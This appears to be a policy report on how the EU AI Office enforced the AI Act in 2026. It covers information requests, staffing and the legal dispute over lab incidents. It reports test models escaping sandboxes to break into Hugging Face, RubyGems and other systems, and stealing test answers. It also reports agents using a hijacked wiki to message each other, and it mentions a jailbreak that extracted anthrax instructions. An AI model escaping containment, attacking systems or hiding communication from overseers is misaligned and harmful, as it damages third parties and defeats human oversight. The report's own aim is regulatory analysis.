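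Some of those companies may not have been late, because the later deadline of August 2027 generally covers their older models. That deadline does not cover models released since August 2025, and failure to publish a summary for one of these is among the easiest breaches to establish, because staff only have to look for the document.

Mätzler thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have used the year before enforcement to check whether their models count as general-purpose or as carrying systemic risk, draft their documentation and appoint a representative. He thinks it also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. His firm sells help with this kind of work, so he has some interest in making the requests sound demanding.

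### How an Article 91 request works

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, which should already exist. It can also ask for additional information, but only what it needs to assess compliance, so a provider could object to a question that went well beyond its legal duties.

A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A representative or lawyer can reply for the provider, but under the European Commission's text of the article, the provider remains fully responsible for its lawyers' mistakes. The Commission can send a request without opening proceedings or suspecting a breach.

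The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The phrase comes from other areas of EU law. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer to a simple request, but not one that does not answer. If the company does not answer, the Commission can demand the information in a binding decision and fine the company if it still does not reply.

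Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. In practice the Commission seems to have adopted the same two steps. Euractiv reports that a company that does not answer a request can receive a second one, and risks a fine if it does not answer that one either. However, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not mention a second request. The Commission could therefore try to fine a company that ignored the first letter, but a letter titled "simple request" would give the company an obvious defence in court.

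The AI Act does not set a standard deadline for answering information requests. Under the implementing regulation of July, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission has to consider the provider's right to be heard and the need for a quick investigation. The time limit starts running on the first working day after the request. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission can refuse if the delay would harm the investigation. The 21-day minimum for replies to preliminary findings does not apply to these requests. The Commission has not said how long the companies had to answer in August.

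An information request restarts the five-year time limit for imposing fines, as does an invitation to a structured dialogue. The single round of letters therefore gave the Commission more time to fine any recipient that was already in breach.

### Why the tool suits a small staff

The provider does most of the work of answering an information request, since its engineers and lawyers find and explain the documents at its expense. The AI Office can also send much the same questions to 30 companies with little more effort than sending them to one. Staff can then compare the answers. If nine developers give only a few employees access to their model weights and a tenth gives hundreds access, staff know to question the tenth further.

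As an illustration, suppose ten developers answered the safety questions and the AI safety unit spent 20 person-days on each reply. That would take 200 person-days, which is half the estimated 400 for an in-depth evaluation of one model for one risk, and 2.5% of the unit's annual working time. Reading the replies would have to take several times as long to seriously burden the unit as a whole. Lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit would do most of the work on the copyright answers.

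Formal answers can also make a later case easier to prove. The unit may need only one contradictory document to show that an answer was false. Showing that a provider's safety testing fell short of the state of the art may require the unit to run its own tests and defend them against the provider's experts. The maximum fine is the same for both breaches.

### Checking the answers

Information requests save work only until the replies arrive, because someone has to read them closely enough to notice what is missing. A company can answer every question truthfully and still reveal very little. For example, a company with excellent security and one with almost none could both truthfully write, "We restrict access to model weights according to role."

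The Commission has not published the questionnaire or the replies. The table gives examples of what a provider could send on each topic and how staff could check it.

| Topic | What a provider could send | How staff could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Security policies, audit reports, lists of who can reach the weights | Ask for the auditors' full findings and records of past intrusions |
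| Access for outside evaluators | Contracts, model versions supplied, time allowed for testing | Compare with the evaluators' own accounts |
| Response to recommendations | Evaluators' reports and the decision on each recommendation | Look for the promised changes in the next model |
| Monitoring after release | Detection methods and the number of cases found | Compare with incident reports and complaints |

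The first row is the hardest to check, because security depends on what people and machines do inside the company. The Commission has no direct power under these rules to inspect premises, conduct interviews or take statements, as the law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out. It has such powers under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Omnibus's inspection powers do not apply here because they cover only AI systems. Staff who doubt a written answer can send another request, talk to the company if it agrees, or move to an evaluation. But an evaluation mainly tests a model, so it would reveal much less about who can enter a data centre.

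The second row is harder than it looks because Article 91 applies only to providers. An outside evaluator can decline to answer the Commission, and its contract with the developer may forbid it from answering.

If only five people in the unit know enough about model security to challenge the replies, the 200 days of work in the example above would take them eight weeks, provided they did nothing else. A second round of questions could take another eight weeks.

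In November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a similar criticism of the whole system in an open letter, which Uuk summarised. They wrote it with the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results.

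### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has also opened three channels through which other people can send it evidence. The European Commission describes who can use each:

- The Complaint Tool is open to any person or organisation, but only for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
- The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or GPAI models.
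- A separate channel is for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, to report that model's provider.

A member of the public can therefore complain about ChatGPT as a product, but this tool is not meant for complaints about the model behind it. The Commission has not said how many reports it has received, so it is too early to judge whether the channels work.

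The whistleblower channel is potentially the most valuable of the three for a small staff. The unit's hardest task is finding out what a provider left out of a long reply, which one of the provider's employees may know. One specific tip, such as the name of an internal test report, could save weeks of reading.

The AI Office promises to keep the information confidential, but this may be hard to reconcile with the provider's right to defend itself. If the Commission cites a leaked document in its preliminary findings, the provider receives a redacted copy and might guess who leaked it if only a few engineers had it. Staff can often avoid the problem by using the tip to write a precise Article 91 request, then relying on the document the provider hands over.

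Downstream providers often know a model well because they test it on their own customers' tasks, but they depend on its provider for their business. If one of their complaints leads to proceedings, the Commission must let them comment before it closes the case without a fine (Article 6 of the Commission's implementing regulation). This gives them some influence over the outcome, but it also gives staff another party to deal with.

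### What followed by December

The Commission's public tone sharpened in September. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

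In the autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents involving their models. On 4 December, a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

There has been no comparable news about the copyright questions. The Commission does not seem to have announced which companies replied, whether any missed the deadline, or whether it sent a second, binding request. Some of the companies may have published their summaries after the letter arrived, which would be an unreported success.

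By then, the exchange of letters had lasted more than three months, during which Anthropic had released two more leading models. Answers about a company's general security practices probably still hold, but answers about how it tested older models may already be out of date.

### The case for dialogue first

The AI Office prefers technical compliance dialogues to using its formal powers, and the European Commission expected the dialogues to continue and, "if anything, intensify" after August. Article 91 allows the Office to hold a dialogue before requesting information but does not require it to.

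This approach has practical advantages. In a meeting, staff can ask an engineer a follow-up question and get an answer the same day, while a written exchange can take weeks and usually goes through the company's lawyers. Companies may also speak more openly about a weakness if they do not expect a fine. Mätzler, who saw the office's approach from the providers' side before August, calls it "very cooperative".

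The evidence for this policy is mixed. Virkkunen's decision to leave out some developers suggests that the Commission had got what it needed from them through the dialogues, which saved both sides work. On copyright, though, the informal approach had failed with many companies. A year after their duties began, they had either published no summary or not replied to the Commission's questions.

The dialogues also fell short with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent its requests about the break-ins because it judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In the spring, the talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had likewise given the office information but not access.

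This is consistent with the policy, since the office did turn to formal requests when talking was not enough. But it suggests that exempting a cooperative company from a formal request is risky. The fines for misleading answers apply to requests under Article 91, so a company that gives a misleading account in an informal meeting has less reason to fear a fine. The office could reduce this risk by sending the company a short formal request to confirm in writing what it said informally.

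### The case for early action against a few developers

SaferAI and other organisations gave the opposite advice in an open letter of July 2026 to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, a research centre whose director also signed. Bengio sits on the Scientific Panel, so one of the AI Office's official advisers was publicly urging it to be bolder.

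The letter called on the Commission to use its powers over models with systemic risk fully and "with confidence and resolve". It argued that the credibility of the rules depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She also wanted the office to concentrate its staff on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She said the office could start with cyber risks but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

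On timing, the Commission partly did what the letter asked. It sent its first requests after three weeks, and it will meet Touzet's six months if it opens proceedings in December or January. It has imposed no penalties, but four months would be very fast for a fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously. A fine would also have political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

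The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, although Touzet argues for concentrating on fewer. This was less wasteful than it looks, because most of the copyright work falls to lawyers, who could not have tested models instead, and the safety questions went to a smaller group of companies. Touzet's argument is much stronger for the AI safety unit, where specialists who read a minor provider's documents have less time for OpenAI or Google.

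By the autumn the Commission had narrowed its attention to two leading developers, apparently because their models had already broken into other organisations' systems. This is close to what Touzet warned against, a regulator that chooses what to examine in response to incidents. A developer with equally weak security but no incident might have heard nothing further. To avoid this, the unit would have to choose some cases by capability and risk, including companies that have had no public incident.

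Concentrating on a few companies also carries risks. No national authority can take on the GPAI providers that the AI Office neglects, and a smaller developer could release a dangerous open-weight model while the specialists were busy elsewhere. A short annual questionnaire to every provider would reduce that risk with little effort, if staff had time to read the replies. The safety unit could still keep most of its time for the leading developers.

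## The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The break-ins became the AI safety unit's hardest case so far. More than four months later, the Commission had sent both companies questions but had not opened a formal investigation. The delay probably had less to do with the unit's size than with the doubtful legal basis for a case and the Commission's choice to rely at first on what the companies volunteered.

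### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a more capable prototype. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off safeguards that normally limit hacking. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its database.

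Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Citing OpenAI's later technical report, Axios wrote that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

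On 28 July OpenAI added that the prototype was an internal research model "never intended for public release" and that the company had deactivated it. This statement later became important to the legal dispute.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did.

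The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

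Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view has some merit, because Anthropic's models used an open connection, while OpenAI's broke out of a closed environment. An investigator would therefore mainly ask OpenAI how it contained its models and Anthropic how it checked its contractor's work.

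Meta reported a similar incident in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission does not appear to have announced any questions to either company about the incidents.

### The EU response from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
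|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | The Next Web publishes Brando Benifei's complaint |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 31 July | Commission officials say both companies briefed them before publication |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| By 9 October | The Commission demands information from both companies about the break-ins |
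| By 24 November | Press reports describe further questions to both |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open that month |

Benifei, an Italian MEP and one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained about the Hugging Face case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web). Three days later, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Both accounts can be true. The companies have no duty to inform Parliament, and Commission officials did not say how much notice they had received, so it could have been a few hours.

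One of the officials said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It took that step in the autumn, after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the general questionnaire in August had already included a security question on whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The October requests were about the incidents themselves, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

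In November the news site Rapporteur reported further questions from the Commission. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Some of these questions overlap with the October requests, so the article may partly describe the same letters. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is as much a research question as a legal one, and only the AI safety unit in the enforcement team is equipped to judge the answer.

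Four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. This was still the latest news when Stanciuc wrote on 6 December.

### The case that the Act does not apply

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described how the break-ins had raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The argument that it does not has three premises:

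1. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
2. The companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened.
3. The models had not yet reached the EU market or entered service.

If all three are true, the companies had no duties under the Act for what happened in those tests.

The first premise is well supported. Recital 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, says the same about product-oriented research, testing and development. The European Commission tells the public that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". A provider's lawyers would quote that sentence in court. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He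 thinks its drafters never foresaw rogue agents escaping from a test (Bot Mutiny).

The second premise is harder to apply once an agent is inside another company's systems. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, held outside a laboratory to gather data. Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, but an accidental escape into them does not fit this definition well.

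The third premise is the weakest. The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so a test of a model already on sale in Europe falls outside it. The premise holds for OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's internal research model if neither company had used its model in a way that counts as putting it into service. But GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship product when the company announced the breach, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were not purely internal models either.

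The date of each test therefore matters. Anthropic says its earliest incidents date to April but does not say which model caused them. Selected partners received Mythos 5 only in June. With very little staff time, the AI Office could clear up much of this by asking when each test ran and when the model first reached a customer in the EU.

OpenAI has also said in its defence that the unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. To answer that, the AI safety unit would have to work out what GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, and it would need the detailed records of the test to do so.

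### The case that it does

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The duties for models with systemic risk cover a model's whole life cycle, including its development.
2. Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, protecting the model, and reporting serious incidents.
3. A model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into other companies' systems is an example of two recognised systemic risks, loss of control and cyberattacks.

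On this view, a provider may have broken the Act if it did not take reasonable steps to foresee and contain such an escape, even one that happened during a test.

The third premise is hard to dispute, and the second comes directly from Article 55. That article also requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would mean little if events before release could never count. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which is roughly the kind of testing that went wrong, so it would be odd if the Act did not cover how safely a provider ran those tests.

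The dispute is mostly about the first premise. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its 2025 guidelines also count a model's life cycle from the start of that run. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, commits companies to managing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

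However, the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation and the code is voluntary, so neither can extend the Act. Article 55 applies to providers of GPAI models, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The article's duties may therefore cover a model from the start of training if the company eventually places it on the market, but may never apply to a prototype that stays in the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

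A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident, which affected the company's EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

The comparison is sensible as policy but has a weak basis in the AI Act's text. The duties for models depend on where a company supplies a model, not on whether the model affects the market. The closest provision, Article 2(1)(c), covers some non-European companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, but it does not mention models. The European Commission has confirmed that an AI agent can count as a system, but the rules for systems mostly concern prohibited uses, high-risk products and transparency,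 so they would not help much with a break-in.

### A narrower case against the released models

The Commission could avoid most of this dispute by building its case around models already on sale. It could use the break-in as evidence that OpenAI had underestimated the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, without having to treat the break-in itself as a breach. Article 55 covers that model's risk assessment regardless of where the evidence came from. People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a broader version of this theory, in which the incidents count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

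The narrower case is the most promising one legally, but it would require more work from the AI safety unit. Both companies had removed safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI could make a similar argument. To refute it, the unit would have to show that the safeguards on the released model were inadequate, probably by running its own evaluation. That could take several hundred person-days, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by September.

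The security duty is less useful because the code's cybersecurity measures mainly protect a model from theft and unauthorised access. They are less suited to stopping an agent from breaking out.

Timing is also a problem, because the disclosed break-ins all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The providers' duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. A breach that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected, would be much easier to fine.

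Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its remedies may not achieve much. OpenAI has deactivated the prototype, so there is nothing to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can always say they have fixed the problem or moved to another model. He thinks regulators should ask how to stop such incidents in future, and suggests restricting models' internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

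A company could also offer binding commitments about how it runs its tests. Anthropic has named two precautions that might have prevented its incidents: checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. Making these binding would probably improve safety more than a fine would, but the unit would have to check compliance for years.

### Reporting serious incidents

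The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" is simpler to enforce in principle. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, so the EU rule may be the main legal duty to report them to a regulator.

It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. It does not mention break-ins as such. The Code of Practice fills part of the gap by setting a reporting deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for other serious harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the rule may not cover future incidents.

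Two incidents that OpenAI confirmed in September show how unevenly the duty works. In one, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. In the other, its models infiltrated RubyGems, a software package site. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the models had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

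| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed or confirmed it | What the EU received |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | 5 September | A formal report, date not published |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | By 12 September | No formal report when the Commission commented in September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 21 July | A briefing before publication |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | A briefing before publication |

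OpenAI therefore formally reported the wiki incident, in which nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, but not the RubyGems incident, in which a public service had to suspend registrations. Soares considers the missing RubyGems report a clear violation of the Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which broke the story, is more cautious because the Act does not specify exactly how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

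The RubyGems case may nevertheless be the easiest of the four to prove. The Commission would have to show that the incident was serious and that OpenAI failed to report it without undue delay, but it would not need to test a model. If the duty to report continued after 2 August, the timing problem would also be smaller. OpenAI could still rely on the exemption for testing, and would probably argue that a few malicious files on a public site were not serious harm.

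It is harder to tell whether the briefings complied with the code. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. If it briefed the Commission before publishing, it did so no later than about a day after the code's five-day deadline, but an informal briefing may not count as the required report.

A reporting rule also works only if the company notices the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, as The Next Web pointed out, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. Hiring more people for the AI safety unit would not change this unless they could also see companies' test records.

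### How much of the delay was due to staffing

| Delay or gap | Most likely main cause | Part played by staffing |
|---|---|---|
| From the spring incidents to their disclosure between July and September | Companies did not notice or did not disclose | Almost none |
| 21 July to 2 August, no formal questions | The Commission had no power to compel answers | None |
| 2 August to early October, no published demand about the break-ins | Reliance on voluntary documents | Probably small |
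| October to December, no formal investigation | Doubts about the law, and slow exchanges | Possibly substantial |

The gap of nearly ten weeks after 2 August is the hardest to excuse. A request for information about two known incidents takes a few days to draft, and the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in that period. It apparently waited to see whether the companies' own documents would be enough. OpenAI's technical report appeared only in late August, which justifies some of the wait. But if the Office had sent a formal request in the first week, the companies would have risked a fine for misleading answers from the start.

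Staffing mattered more after October, when someone had to check the replies. At 15 minutes each, reading Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would take one person about 4,400 working days, more than half of the unit's annual capacity. A random sample of 1% would take 44 days. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, almost certainly with automated help. The unit could do something similar if it had the records and the right tools, so access to the records is probably a bigger obstacle than reading time.

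The case also suits the unit's strength in cybersecurity, since most of the evidence concerns the security of test environments. But the same specialists would have to examine both companies and handle any new incident at Google or Meta.

The legal doubt would remain even if the evaluation unit were larger, because resolving it is mainly the job of the regulation and compliance unit and the Commission's central Legal Service. Losing the first case could do lasting damage, since a court might confirm the broad version of the exemption. It would be reasonable to take two months to choose the right legal theory.

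### Political pressure

The Commission also had political reasons to be careful. Soares reported that after it announced its fine against Google in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". According to a New York Times article of 27 September, which Uuk summarised, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation and were weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of doing so if other countries did not follow. The article called the Hugging Face breach a "murky area" for enforcement.

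Von der Leyen also wants the companies' cooperation. In her State of the Union address in September, she said she would bring the leading AI laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, and opening an investigation of two of them that month would have made it awkward to invite them.

Some evidence suggests that American pressure did not hold the case back. The Commission fined Google while the same pressure was building. The US Federal Trade Commission was also demanding documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny. That makes it harder for Washington to present the EU's questions as an attack on American companies. Trump's position weakened in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The report that investigations were near came a month later, but the companies' replies had also arrived by then, so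 the timing is only weak evidence that American pressure had delayed the case.

Axel Voss, who belongs to von der Leyen's party and is usually her ally, has been one of the sharpest critics of the Commission's pace. After the break-ins he told a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes, and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. In 2024 he had complained about staffing, but the Commission's working methods are a better explanation than a staff shortage for what happened in the ten weeks after 2 August.

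In mid-September a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in reply to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. Around the time of Voss's criticism, Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Benifei agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

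## Comparison with other evaluators and regulators

The AI safety unit has far fewer testers than Britain's AI Security Institute and roughly the same budget as the US government's evaluation centre, but neither body can fine a company or order it to change a model. Among enforcers, the closest precedent is the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which issued its first fine two years after opening its first formal case. Independent evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026, with some kinds of access that the British institute lacks.

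| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over companies | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit (EU) | 38 | About €8–12 million a year (estimate) | Compulsory evaluations; the Commission can fine and restrict | Can demand it since August 2026 | Questions to AI companies, no known evaluation |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical in 2026 | About £60 million a year | None | Voluntary | Published tests of leading models |
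| US centre | No recent figure | $10–15 million a year | None of its own | Voluntary | Stopped publishing in 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | $71 million in pledges for all of METR's work | None | Employee-like | One report, with most of the key evidence redacted |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | 6 from Apollo Research, others unknown | Varies by assessor | None | Selected models and records | Reports planned |
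| DSA team (EU) | About 138 full-time equivalents | €46 million in 2025 | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Documents, interviews, inspections | 19 proceedings and one fine by the end of 2025 |

The Commission does not seem to publish a budget for the AI safety unit, so the figure in the table is an estimate based on the cost of similar staff. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which accounts for DSA spending, gives the average cost of an official or temporary agent in 2025 as €237,657, including buildings, IT and social contributions. A contract agent cost €126,839. Thirty-eight people would cost between €4.8 million and €9.0 million a year, depending on their contracts. The €9.08 million tender for outside evaluation work would add about €3 million a year if the Commission spreads it over three years.

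Headcounts are comparable only where staff do similar work. An evaluator mostly needs people who can build and run tests, while an enforcer also needs lawyers and case handlers. The safety unit's 38 staff are therefore best compared with the British institute's technical staff, and the 72 people across the two enforcement units are best compared with the DSA team. Comparing the AI Office's 145 staff with the British institute's 250 would be misleading because much of the office does other work.

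### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It now reports more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy, but gives no new total. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives "roughly 100 employees" for the whole institute in May. That figure probably covers only the technical staff, since otherwise the institute would have lost more than half its people in nine months.

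On these figures, Britain has at least two and a half times as many technical staff as the AI safety unit has staff in total. The British staff also don't have to conduct compliance dialogues or support legal cases. However, some of them do research that has little to do with testing particular models, such as a study of whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Differences in pay and nationality rules explain part of the staffing gap.

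The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer gives for the AI Office. By May 2026 the total was £360 million, which evidently covers several years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which implies roughly £60 million a year. In October the British government added £120 million, enough for about two more years at that rate, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

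The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It shares the results with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

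That last step is voluntary, so the institute cannot order a fix if a company disagrees with a finding or decides that the fix would cost too much. The institute also receives no information about how companies train their leading models, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

The AI Office is in nearly the opposite position. It has a right to training documentation, but there is no public record of it testing a frontier model itself. The two bodies could help each other. A British test might show the safety unit which company to question, but it could not replace the evaluation the Commission needs before it orders mitigation.

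The British institute has also had gaps in its leadership. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in May. By the end of November it had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute kept publishing during this period, so the long vacancy at the safety unit explains at most part of that unit's thin record.

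### The US centre

The US government founded its centre under President Biden as part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies share information with it voluntarily.

In November 2026 the US centre had no permanent director. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director.

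Sources disagree about the centre's budget. ABC News gives $10 million a year, while NIST put the figure at $11 million in June and planned to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even the planned $28 million would be about a third of the British budget.

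The centre's more serious problem is its loss of independence. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports of an instruction to stop publishing test results for frontier models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST still lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the halt either came after that assessment or did not cover it.

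Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The letter from Budd's office also notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave AI security tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, among others, so the centre may be losing influence within the government as well.

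The US centre and the AI safety unit have similar budgets, and both have spent long periods without a permanent head. But an EU regulation sets out the AI Office's tasks, so the Commission could not abolish them by informal instruction. A Commission that feared American retaliation could instead leave a case unresolved, which would be less visible.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

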